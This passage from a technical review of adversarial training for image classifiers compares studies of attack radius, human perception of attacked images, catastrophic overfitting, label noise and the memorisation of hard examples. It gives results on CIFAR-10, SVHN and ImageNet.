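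Only three people labelled the images, and all of them worked on the project. Some of the images were probably hard to recognise from the start. The model's natural accuracy is 93.68%, so it gets 632 of the 10,000 test images wrong without any attack, and these are included in the 2,629. The rule for invalid images is based only on the labels given to the attacked versions, so it can't separate images that the attack spoiled from those that were already unclear. This problem affects the share of deceptive images less, since the model and most of the labellers had to agree on one wrong class, but a few of those images could also have been misleading before the attack.

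The mixture problem depends on whether training attacks do the same thing. An appendix to the paper, titled "Adversarial Training Images Can Be Invalid", gives only one example, the same test image of a horse after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues think it looks like a dog, a horse, or something in between, and that the version made by the stronger AutoAttack looks like a dog. They call this result preliminary. It shows that a standard training attack can blur the class of an image, but not how often this happens over a training run.

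Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a larger experiment with people, using higher-resolution photographs. They showed 119 online workers each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. They had attacked some of the images using an ordinary network, and others using networks with different amounts of adversarial training.

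Gaziv and colleagues limited the size of a perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure. At a size of 30, attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but attacks on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time doesn't explain it.

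A perturbation of 30 is large for adversarial training, however, and ten times the size of those used to train that network. Changing every pixel value of these photographs by 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 radius, would give a perturbation of about 12, so the headline result uses perturbations about two and a half times as large. People also needed perturbations about twice as large as comparable networks did before they made mistakes at the same rate. The study shows that attacks on robust models can change what people see, but it doesn't show that attacks of the size used in training usually do.

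Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a plausible explanation for why the model's robustness matters so much. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% confidence to a given class. With an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise and vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural images of a class vary in only about ten. An attacker can therefore make such a network classify an image as a dog without drawing anything that looks like one. With the most robust networks, the images vary in only around 250 directions, and some are recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The more robust a network is, the more an attack has to change the visible content of an image to fool it.

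Even so, robust networks and people often disagree. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image in a set designed to make robust ImageNet networks disagree with one another. Another 17 robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik chose images on which networks were likely to fail, so agreement on ordinary attacked images may well be higher. Still, an attack that changes a robust network's classification from horse to dog won't always change a person's.

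*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports visible changes at the usual radius of 8/255. It concerns a CIFAR-100 classifier that combines predictions made at several image resolutions. When attacks within this radius fooled the classifier, they "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way. The note gives no count, so it supports the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues without making it more precise.

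These results suggest that the two kinds of mixing are most common at different times. Mixing in the last layers is most complete in a network with no robustness, where every attack succeeds and the images look unchanged to people. Visible changes should become more common as the network becomes robust, late in training or in very strong models. Zhang and colleagues' account is mainly about the first kind, because they worry most that strong attacks at the start will "kill" the training. Invalid images, which no longer fit their original label, can't explain a failure that early. If training on them with that label does harm, it should do so later.

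### How an image can look like a dog without being near one

An attacked image can look like another class to people while its pixel values remain far from those of every training image in that class. In CIFAR-10, each training image of a horse is at least 0.212 from every training image of a dog. After an attack at 8/255, the horse image is still at least 0.181 from every dog image, even if everyone who looks at it sees a dog.

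The two findings are compatible because distance to the nearest training image does not measure what an image shows. The distance that Yang and colleagues use is the largest difference in any single pixel value. If a photograph of a black dog against a white wall shifts sideways by one pixel, some values along the dog's outline may change from 0 to 1, which puts the two versions as far apart as any two images can be, though people would hardly notice the shift. In every dataset that Park and colleagues measured, some images of the same class were at this maximum distance from each other. Conversely, small changes to many pixels can alter an outline or the texture of fur while the distance stays tiny. The 50,000 training images are also spread very thinly through the space of possible images, so an image that looks like a dog can easily exist close to an image of a horse without being in the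 dataset.

For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues blended a photograph towards a real photograph from the target category, up to the same limit of 30. This brought it closer to an actual example of that category, but people were no more likely to choose the category than before. The attack on the robust network used the same amount of change, without aiming at any particular photograph, and made people choose the target category 60% of the time.

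The same distinction explains why two of the papers seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues conclude that nothing in these datasets prevents a classifier from being both accurate and robust, while Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 is impossible. Yang and colleagues count a classifier as correct if it returns the original label everywhere within the radius. Their nearest-image classifier does this for the training images, and would still call the altered horse a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues consider a classifier whose labels roughly match people's, which would call the altered horse a dog and be marked wrong.

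## How much do stronger training attacks harm accuracy and robustness, and when do they help?

As the perturbation radius used in training grows, natural accuracy falls. Robust accuracy usually rises at first, by smaller and smaller amounts, and in some experiments it then collapses. The collapse happens at radii too small for attacked training images of different classes to coincide, so overlap in pixel space can't be the cause.

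### Raising the radius

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with attack radii from 0.03 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.06 on SVHN. The training attack took up to ten steps, each a tenth of the radius. Training lasted 80 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 that dropped to 0.001 at epoch 60. In the main tests, the attack radius was always 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN, so the test didn't get harder as the training radius grew.

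Natural accuracy fell as the training radius increased. Robust accuracy rose slightly and then dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues write that standard adversarial training "basically fails" beyond that point, and they attribute the failure to severe mixing of the classes. The table compares the radii at which robust accuracy dropped sharply with the smallest radii at which attacked training images of different classes could coincide.

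| Dataset | Radii tested | Robust accuracy collapses above about | Attacked images can first meet at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.047 |

On both datasets, the collapse occurs at roughly 60% of the radius at which any two images of different classes would first conflict. Even at a radius of 0.106, only the closest such pair in CIFAR-10 would conflict. Overlap in pixels would ruin training only if a large share of the images had an image of another class within reach, which would take a much larger radius.

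Mixing inside the network is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues expected it, and training did collapse at the smaller radius on the dataset with the closer classes. But two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and these two differ in many other ways. Attacked birds and deer mix heavily in the plots for a radius of 0.031, but standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 works at that radius. So mixing in the last layers of a network that is not yet robust is not enough to "kill" training.

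Liang and colleagues also varied the attack radius and report no collapse. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PreActResNet-18, a close variant, on SVHN. As the radius grew, robust accuracy kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts, while natural accuracy kept falling. Their attack was at least as thorough as Zhang and colleagues' attack. It took ten steps, each a quarter of the radius, so a pixel value could reach the limit and turn back. Zhang and colleagues' ten steps add up to exactly the radius, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if the gradient never changes direction.

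The difference may come mostly from the ranges of radii tested. The models that Liang and colleagues single out have radii of 6/255 and 8/255 (0.024 and 0.031). Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep starts at 0.03, and the collapse comes at about 15/255 (0.059). Below that point, both groups find that a larger radius slightly improves robustness but lowers natural accuracy. The SVHN results are harder to reconcile, because the collapse there begins at about 0.03, close to the usual radius of 0.031. Something in the training set-up probably contributed.

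### When training fails to find a good classifier

Training can collapse even when the training examples don't conflict, because it may fail to reach a good classifier that exists. The clearest case is Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which failed when they trained it at a radius of 24/255 (0.094) from the start but not when they raised the radius gradually. That radius is well above the one at which Zhang and colleagues' training collapsed.

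The example of two points on a line suggests how such a failure could happen. Early in training, a network has learned so little that a large attack can push the loss very high on almost every image. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, whatever the attacker does. While the attack keeps the loss above that level, the easiest way to lower it is to respond less to the input. A network that has stopped responding has learned little that further training can improve. When the radius starts small, the network can learn to recognise the classes before the attack becomes severe.

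Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found a similar failure in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* They took an adversarially trained Swin transformer, a large image classifier, and trained it further on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. When they updated all the parameters, neither seven-step PGD nor a single-step attack led to a good solution at a radius of 24/255. Training only the final classification layer remained stable even at 32/255, although robustness at that radius was low.

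Full training starts from the same parameters as the restricted training and could leave the earlier layers unchanged, so it could reach any classifier that the restricted training can produce. A better solution at 24/255 was therefore possible with these images, but full training didn't find it.

Zhang and colleagues find that their early-stopped attack keeps robust accuracy up at larger perturbation radii, and they take this as evidence for the mixture claim. However, a gentler attack in the first epochs would also help a network that struggles early in training, so the result fits both explanations.

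### When the attack removes the information about the class

Strong training attacks can also do harm without bringing any example near another class. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied attacks that concentrate on the part of an image that shows its class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker blacks out a two-by-two-pixel square wherever this does the most damage. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the attacker either blurs the bird as if it were moving or changes its brightness. People can see these changes, but the image still clearly belongs to its original class.

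Networks were trained on small random subsets of each dataset, with and without adversarial training, and then tested under the same kind of attack. With very few images, adversarial training made networks less robust than ordinary training did. For the lighting attack, it hurt below about 200 training images and helped above that number. For the blur attack, it hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. With the CIFAR-10 masks, it also went from hurting to helping as the number of images grew.

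Weaker training attacks produced more robust networks on these small datasets. With about 20 bird photographs, robust error rose as the training radius grew. In the mask experiments, the training attack used the gradient to shortlist promising positions for the square, then tried each one. A longer shortlist made the attack more exact but the trained network less robust. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as ending training early, didn't remove the effect.

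Clarysse and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of robust error. The network may already misclassify the natural image, or the attack may change its prediction. Robust error is at most the sum of these two rates. In training with 20 bird photographs, a larger attack radius made the network's predictions slightly harder to change but produced many more errors on natural images.

They also prove that this happens in a simple linear model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and d coordinates. The first coordinate is the signal, which equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining coordinates are random noise. The attacker can shift the signal by up to ε, which is less than r/2. The training set has fewer than d − 1 examples.

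With so few examples, a classifier can separate the training set using the noise alone, because in many dimensions some direction will always happen to fit the labels. Let γ be the margin by which the noise alone can separate them. Training to convergence yields the classifier with the widest margin, which weights the two sources of information in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{weight on signal}}{\text{weight on noise}}=\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\gamma}$$

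The training attack weakens the signal and leaves the noise alone, so the classifier relies more on the noise. This works on the training set, where the noise happens to fit, but is useless on new examples. If the noise has a variance of 1, the robust error on new examples is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This error rises steadily with the training radius.

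For example, with r = 12, d = 1,000 and 50 training examples, the values in one of the team's simulations, the noise margin γ is about 4.5. Against a test attack of radius 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of about 2% for ordinary training and about 31% for adversarial training at the same radius.

None of this involves mixing, because the attack never moves an example past the midpoint between the classes, every label stays correct, and a classifier that looks only at the first coordinate gets every attacked example right. More data also helps, since γ shrinks as the number of examples grows, but it would not help if the labels conflicted. The effect may be small in ordinary CIFAR-10 training, which uses all 50,000 images and an attack that isn't confined to the class signal.

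### Using a stronger attack late in training

Zhang and colleagues recommend training at a larger radius than the one the network will face. When they raised the test radius to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, networks trained at larger radii did better, until the radius was so large that training collapsed.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, argue for increasing attack strength partway through training to remedy robust overfitting. In their experiments, robust accuracy on test images held steady while the learning rate was constant and began to fall whenever they lowered it. A PreActResNet-18 trained with ordinary PGD had 47.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best point and 42.31% at the end of training.

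In their explanation, an attack makes a network mistake a dog for a cat by adding faint patterns that the network associates with cats. With large parameter updates, the network can't memorise these patterns image by image, so it has to rely on features that the attack can't easily change. Smaller updates let it fit finer detail. It then learns that certain images with cat patterns are dogs, and starts to treat some cat patterns as evidence for "dog". An attacker can then more easily turn a new cat photograph into a "dog", because the photograph already contains some of those patterns.

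Wang and colleagues tested this account by collecting adversarial examples that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and running later versions of the same network on them. The later versions still classified fewer than 25% of the examples correctly without a drop in the learning rate, but classified most of them correctly after a drop. Errors on test images also changed as predicted. Before the drop, attacks on training images made the network misclassify dogs as cats, and after it, attacks on test images made the network misclassify more cats as dogs.

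In both this explanation and the mixture claim, adversarial examples have features of another class, and the network learns something false by fitting their labels. But Zhang and colleagues recommend weakening the attack so that the examples are easier to fit, while Wang and colleagues recommend strengthening it so that the network can't memorise them.

Wang and colleagues tried radii of 8/255, 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255 after the learning rate dropped, with more attack steps at larger radii. All the larger radii reduced robust overfitting. The best was 12/255, which gave more than 57% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for a network whose parameters were a running average over recent training steps. At 16/255 the attack was too strong and hurt robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' training collapsed at a similar radius, but a bad start can't explain the harm here, because these networks had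 already trained at 8/255 for many epochs. Wang and colleagues think such a strong attack stops the network from learning useful robust features.

They also varied the radius over whole training runs, up to 20/255. Robust overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and became milder at larger radii. The milder overfitting is only limited evidence in favor of strong attacks, because a network that never becomes very robust has less robustness to lose.

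Their full method, ReBAT, uses an averaged network and a smaller drop in the learning rate, and penalises the network being trained when its predictions differ from those of the averaged one. A second version, ReBAT++, adds the stronger late attack. Wang and Liu (2025) repeated the comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, with a radius of 10/255 for the late attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at the end of training, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

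| Experiment | Network | Natural accuracy, without → with stronger late attack | Robust accuracy, without → with stronger late attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 81.91% → 78.85% | 51.22% → 51.39% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.52% → 81.59% | 54.80% → 54.91% |
| Wang and Liu | PreActResNet-18 | 82.05% → 78.82% | 50.70% → 51.09% |

In each case the stronger attack lowers natural accuracy by three to four points and raises robust accuracy by less than half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, Wang and colleagues report a larger gain in robust accuracy, from 19.79% to 20.51%, but natural accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Wang and Liu consider this a bad trade-off and advise against using the stronger attack by default. Most of the protection against robust overfitting comes from the rest of the method, since even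 without the stronger attack, ReBAT's robust accuracy at the end of training is about as high as its peak.

### When a weak attack makes training collapse

Training on a weaker attack can also harm robustness. Researchers like FGSM, a single-step attack, because it takes little compute, but training on it can lead to catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes this as a sudden fall in robustness to multi-step attacks, to 0% within a few epochs, while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly.

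FGSM's single step raises the loss only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient at the starting point. A network can therefore make FGSM ineffective by changing how its loss varies around each image, so that the step misses the high-loss inputs that still exist within the radius. The network is then in effect training on natural images, and the problem does not show up in its training loss.

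Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this process for a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a second run with frequent checkpoints, the steepest part of the fall took only 75 batches. Over 100 batches around the collapse, natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions in which the training attack and PGD moved images was 0.82 before the collapse and 0.00 afterwards (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Even a three-step attack did not reveal the problem, since accuracy under it rose to 86%.

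Pan also looked at why training doesn't repair the damage. Moving in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Because the loss is almost flat along this path, training does little to move the parameters back. The averaged parameters stayed robust throughout the collapse, so returning to them whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points may be a fix that takes little compute.

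Pan combined this reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on natural and attacked images. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, whereas half of the runs without the reset did. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged parameters, and each run took about half as long. Training therefore doesn't need a thorough search for the worst perturbation, as long as the attack keeps finding examples the network hasn't learned to handle. The reset works only while the averaged parameters are still robust, so it fails with plain FGSM training, where they eventually lose their robustness too.

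*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. On this account, the network learns to recognise the perturbation instead of the object because a single attack step can produce only a limited range of directions. PGD perturbations seem more closely tied to the content of the image. The account fits Pan's finding that the network still resists the training attack after losing robustness to others.

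The network's starting point also matters. Zhao and Bagchi found no catastrophic overfitting at 4/255 or 8/255 when they used FGSM to fine-tune a network that was already robust, but a ResNet-50 trained from scratch at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD. FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter of the time of PGD fine-tuning. Its robust accuracy was lower by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and its natural accuracy was slightly higher at both radii.

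A radius that is too large for some of the images can also cause catastrophic overfitting. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the images in each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when the larger radius applied to high-confidence images, but catastrophic overfitting became more likely when it applied to low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified.

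Zhao and colleagues then divided each batch of 128 images into 32 groups of four and halved the attack radius to 4/255 for the lowest-confidence group. Natural accuracy rose by 1.06 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. Weakening the attack on about 3% of the images improved both measures, which supports the idea that full-strength attacks on some images do more harm than good. However, they selected these images by confidence, and low confidence doesn't show that the attacked versions resemble natural examples of another class.

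## Do strong adversarial examples carry the wrong labels?

Adversarial training gives every attacked image the label of the natural image it came from. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that this label can be partly wrong even when the attacked image is far from any other class. If an attack makes a photograph of a cat slightly harder to recognise, the label "cat" should be slightly less certain, but training still treats it as certain. They call this mismatch label noise and use it to explain robust overfitting.

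The mixture claim requires adversarial examples made from cat images to lie among natural truck images. Label noise requires much less, because the attack only has to make some other class slightly more likely. If the label-noise account is right, strong attacks during training could do harm even at perturbation radii where no mixing occurs.

### From shifted probabilities to wrong labels

Dong, Liu and Shang treat the class of an image as a set of probabilities, which they call the true label distribution. A clear photograph of a cat might have a 100% chance of being a cat, and a blurred one a 90% chance, with 10% for dog. They assume that the original dataset contains no labelling errors, so its labels follow this distribution. An attack then changes an image's true label distribution but not its assigned label.

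They measure the gap between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If an attack moves an image from 100% cat to 90% cat and 10% dog, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A lemma turns this distance into a minimum share of wrong labels. Let Y be the true label of an input x, Ỹ its assigned label, and pₑ the share of the N training examples on which the two differ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

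$$p_e\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_x\left\|P(\tilde{Y}\mid x)-P(Y\mid x)\right\|_{TV}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where 𝔼ₓ is the average over inputs. The reason is that two labels can't agree more often than their distributions overlap. If one is always "cat" and the other is "cat" 90% of the time, they must differ at least 10% of the time. The square root allows for chance in a finite sample. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is only 0.6 percentage points.

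Dong, Liu and Shang illustrate this with a set of identical images that certainly belong to one class. With ten classes, an attack might lower the probability of that class to 90% and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining nine. The distance is again 0.1, so about 10% of the assigned labels are wrong. If an attack did this to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 5,000 labels would be wrong. They conclude that even slightly distorting every image creates a lot of label noise.

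The arithmetic is right, but nobody could pick out those 5,000 images and relabel them. The original class is still by far the most likely one for every image, so a classifier that learned the assigned labels perfectly would still choose the most likely class each time, but with too much confidence. Ordinary label noise gives similar images different labels, whereas in this example they all get the same label when about one in ten should differ. The known harm from ordinary label noise may therefore not carry over.

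### What the theorem proves

The example simply assumes a 10% shift. The main theorem tries to derive the shift from the attack. It considers a single-step attack on an ideal classifier, one that returns the true label distribution for every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels in the attacked training set satisfies

$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

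- ε is the perturbation radius.
- q is the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the labelled class over the natural images. It equals 1 if every image is unambiguous.
- L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes.
- σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the radius, where curvature means how quickly the slope changes.

The term with 1 − q estimates how far the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. If that probability is below 1, the proof compares the image with the closest point where the probability is exactly 1. The slope is zero at that point, so the further away the image is, the steeper the slope at the image must be, and the more a step of size ε can lower the probability. The term with ε² corrects for the change in slope during the step, and the square root is the same allowance for chance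 as in the lemma.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on label noise, so Dong, Liu and Shang overstate the result when they say it shows that label noise is proportional to the radius and the data quality. The bound is also often uninformative. If every natural image is unambiguous, as in their own example of identical images, q is 1 and the bound's only positive term vanishes, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise.

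The bound also fails at large radii. A little calculus shows that, leaving aside the allowance for chance, it is highest at

$$\varepsilon=\frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L\,\sigma_M}$$

and falls to zero at twice that radius. Beyond this point it is negative, which is no information, since a share of labels can't be negative anyway. The true amount of noise may well keep growing as attacks strengthen, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

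Nobody knows L or the two curvatures for photographs, because they describe the ideal classifier. The smallest curvature, σₘ, is taken over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and in many directions a small change probably has almost no effect on the class. If so, σₘ is close to zero, and so is the guaranteed noise.

A second theorem replaces the ideal classifier with a trained network and subtracts further terms for the network's errors. The proof bounds these errors by grouping nearby training images and comparing the network's predictions with the average label in each group. This works badly on CIFAR-10 because the images are far apart. If every image needs its own group, the bound on the error is at least 4.3 (for ten classes and δ = 0.05), although the total variation distance can't exceed 1. Wider groups shrink this term but increase another. Dong, Liu and Shang acknowledge that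 a network's predictions may approximate the true distribution poorly, especially without careful regularisation.

### Overfitting on a fixed set of attacked images

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images once, using ten PGD steps against an already robust network. They kept the original labels and trained a new network on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs with standard training. At ε = 16/255, the test error fell and then rose markedly, which did not happen with unaltered images. Gaussian noise at a radius of 80/255 made the test error about as high as the attack did, but caused no overfitting.

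The attacked images were fixed during training, so an attack that adapts to the network can't explain the overfitting. The comparison with Gaussian noise also suggests that making images harder isn't enough to cause it. However, an attack also adds patterns that networks associate with other classes, and a network could learn something false from these even if people still saw the original class. The experiment therefore shows that the labels mislead the network, but not that the true class probabilities have changed. Labels given by people suggest that these probabilities do change at 8/255, but only for a minority of attacked images. The experiment also used twice the usual radius, and the overfitting was prominent only when the radius was relatively large.

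In adversarial training itself, robust overfitting varied with the radius and the data quality as the theory predicts. To vary the quality, Dong, Liu and Shang scored each training image by the average confidence of ten robust networks in its correct class, then trained on the highest-scoring images. But high-scoring images are also easy, so this result fits any theory that attributes robust overfitting to hard images. The link with the radius also has exceptions. For example, overfitting was milder at radii above about 10/255 in the ReBAT experiments.

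Very long training runs provide less direct evidence. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of a fairly large network fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Researchers had already seen this second fall in ordinary training, usually when the training set had a lot of label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang take the resemblance as a sign that adversarial training contains label noise too. I would not put much weight on this, though, because different causes can produce the same curve.

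### Softer labels

If the assigned labels are too confident, one remedy is to spread some of their probability over other classes. Dong, Liu and Shang first train one network adversarially, then use its predictions on attacked images as labels for a second network of the same design. Training one network on another's predictions is called distillation, and the first network is called the teacher.

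Two settings control how soft the labels are. The temperature T divides the teacher's class scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes its predictions less confident. The mixing weight λ combines the prediction with the original label. If the teacher gives the correct class 60% and λ is 0.8, the new label gives that class 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. Dong, Liu and Shang choose the values that best predict the labels of attacked images held out from training. On CIFAR-10, these were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8.

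With these labels, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of CIFAR-10 training rose from 41.42% to 48.80%, while natural accuracy hardly changed (84.91% and 84.47%). An earlier version of the method, with T = 2 and λ = 0.5, reached 46.33%. On CIFAR-100, the tuned labels raised final robust accuracy from 19.75% to 26.24%. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the drop in robust accuracy late in training, since the peak on CIFAR-10 rose by only 1.7 points. The tuning matters less when combined with other techniques. When both versions used averaged parameters and a second, normally trained teacher, they finished at 50.05% and 49.89%.

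### Memorising hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, reached a similar diagnosis with a different experiment. They gave all the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and adversarially trained a large network with perturbations of up to 8/255. With TRADES, the network learned the random labels for nearly 100% of the images, both natural and attacked, but with PGD training it failed to converge.

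The TRADES result is further evidence that attacked CIFAR-10 images don't conflict in pixel space, because no network could fit random labels this well if attacks could make many pairs of differently labelled images identical. The failure of PGD training shows again that training can miss a solution that exists. Dong, Xu and colleagues trace this failure to unstable gradients. They prove that when the parameters change, the gradient of the adversarial loss can change by up to 2εK more than the gradient of the natural loss, where K limits how fast the gradient varies with the input, so the extra instability can grow with the attack radius ε. When they started with the loss on natural images and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones, PGD training converged even on random labels.

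They attribute robust overfitting to images that lie so close to the decision boundary that no confident label suits their attacked versions. In their account, the network learns the easier images first and later memorises the hard ones, along with labels that may be noisy. They found that largely the same images have a high adversarial loss in two separately trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), so difficulty depends mostly on the image and not on the training run. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because a hard image can still be correctly labelled.

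Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises new predictions that depart from it. This prevents sudden jumps to high confidence on images that the network had classified with low confidence for many epochs.

### Are the easy examples to blame instead?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to small-loss examples, which the network already fits well. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and removed attacked images according to their current loss. Removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, but removing large-loss images at about epoch 100, just before overfitting normally begins, did not. They suggest that as a network becomes more robust,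 the attack becomes too weak to make some images difficult, and that fitting those images further does harm.

This suggests using stronger attacks, whereas the label-noise account suggests weaker ones or softer labels. But the two accounts overlap. Most of the damage in Yu and colleagues' experiments came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100, which would include images the network had just memorised. Removing every image once its loss is small also prevents the network from fully memorising hard images. Label noise is harder to reconcile with the finding that removing large-loss images did not stop overfitting, because this should have removed many of the hard images before the network memorised them.

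Yu and colleagues propose raising an attacked image's loss whenever it falls below a threshold, which they set at 1.5 for CIFAR-10. At that loss, the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, so the method takes effect long before the network is confident. The better of their two versions temporarily shifts the network's parameters to raise these small losses, then computes the training update at the shifted parameters.

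The other version, which rescales the loss, shows that a method can remove robust overfitting and still leave a network much less robust, so the absence of overfitting is not enough to measure success. Under 20-step PGD, its robust accuracy barely fell between the peak and the end of training, from 56.90% to 56.87%. Under AutoAttack, it finished at 26.93%, far below the 42.08% of ordinary PGD training.

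The table compares the remedies on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 or a close variant and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Study | Remedy | Peak robust accuracy, without → with | Final robust accuracy, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Tuned soft labels from a robust teacher | 47.35% → 49.05% | 41.42% → 48.80% |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Penalty for departing from average past predictions | 47.74% → 50.59% | 41.84% → 49.62% |
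| Yu and colleagues | Parameter shift that raises small losses | 47.99% → 50.70% | 42.08% → 50.32% |

The three remedies produce similar gains even though their diagnoses differ. All three make it harder for the network to reach high confidence on attacked training images, so their success can't show which diagnosis is right.

### Replacing the labels with random ones

Experiments in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) distinguish between the explanations better. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten random starts for each. They evaluated every network at its most robust epoch and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, which they call robustly unlearnable.

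They then shuffled the labels of these images and ran ordinary PGD training. The network still memorised nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage.

This result is a problem for the strict version of the label-noise account. If partly wrong labels on hard images caused robust overfitting, making most of those labels completely wrong should have made it worse. Robust overfitting seems to depend on the network memorising these images, whatever their labels. The result therefore fits the memorisation half of Dong, Xu and colleagues' explanation much better than the half about noisy labels.

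The labels of hard images do contain useful information. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Assigning random labels to the hardest 5,000 barely affected robust accuracy, in line with Lee and Chung's result, but it lowered natural accuracy. The original labels must therefore have helped the network classify natural images.

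Lee and colleagues also removed 10,000 images at a time:

| Images removed | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

This counts against the idea that easy images cause the harm. It doesn't refute Yu and colleagues directly, since they selected images by their loss at the time, and a hard image has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that the harmful examples are hard images that the network eventually fits. (Lee and colleagues go on to soften labels in proportion to difficulty.)

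The number of unlearnable images also depends on the radius and the network. For ResNet-18, Lee and Chung found 38 at a radius of 2/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. A much larger network had 1,559 at 8/255. They conclude that these images are too difficult for a given network to learn robustly, not inherently mislabelled. Larger networks may have memorised more of these images by their most robust epoch, in which case the comparison overstates the difference between networks. Still, the increase with radius could explain why stronger attacks cause more overfitting even if they leave the true labels unchanged.

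### Why soft labels help

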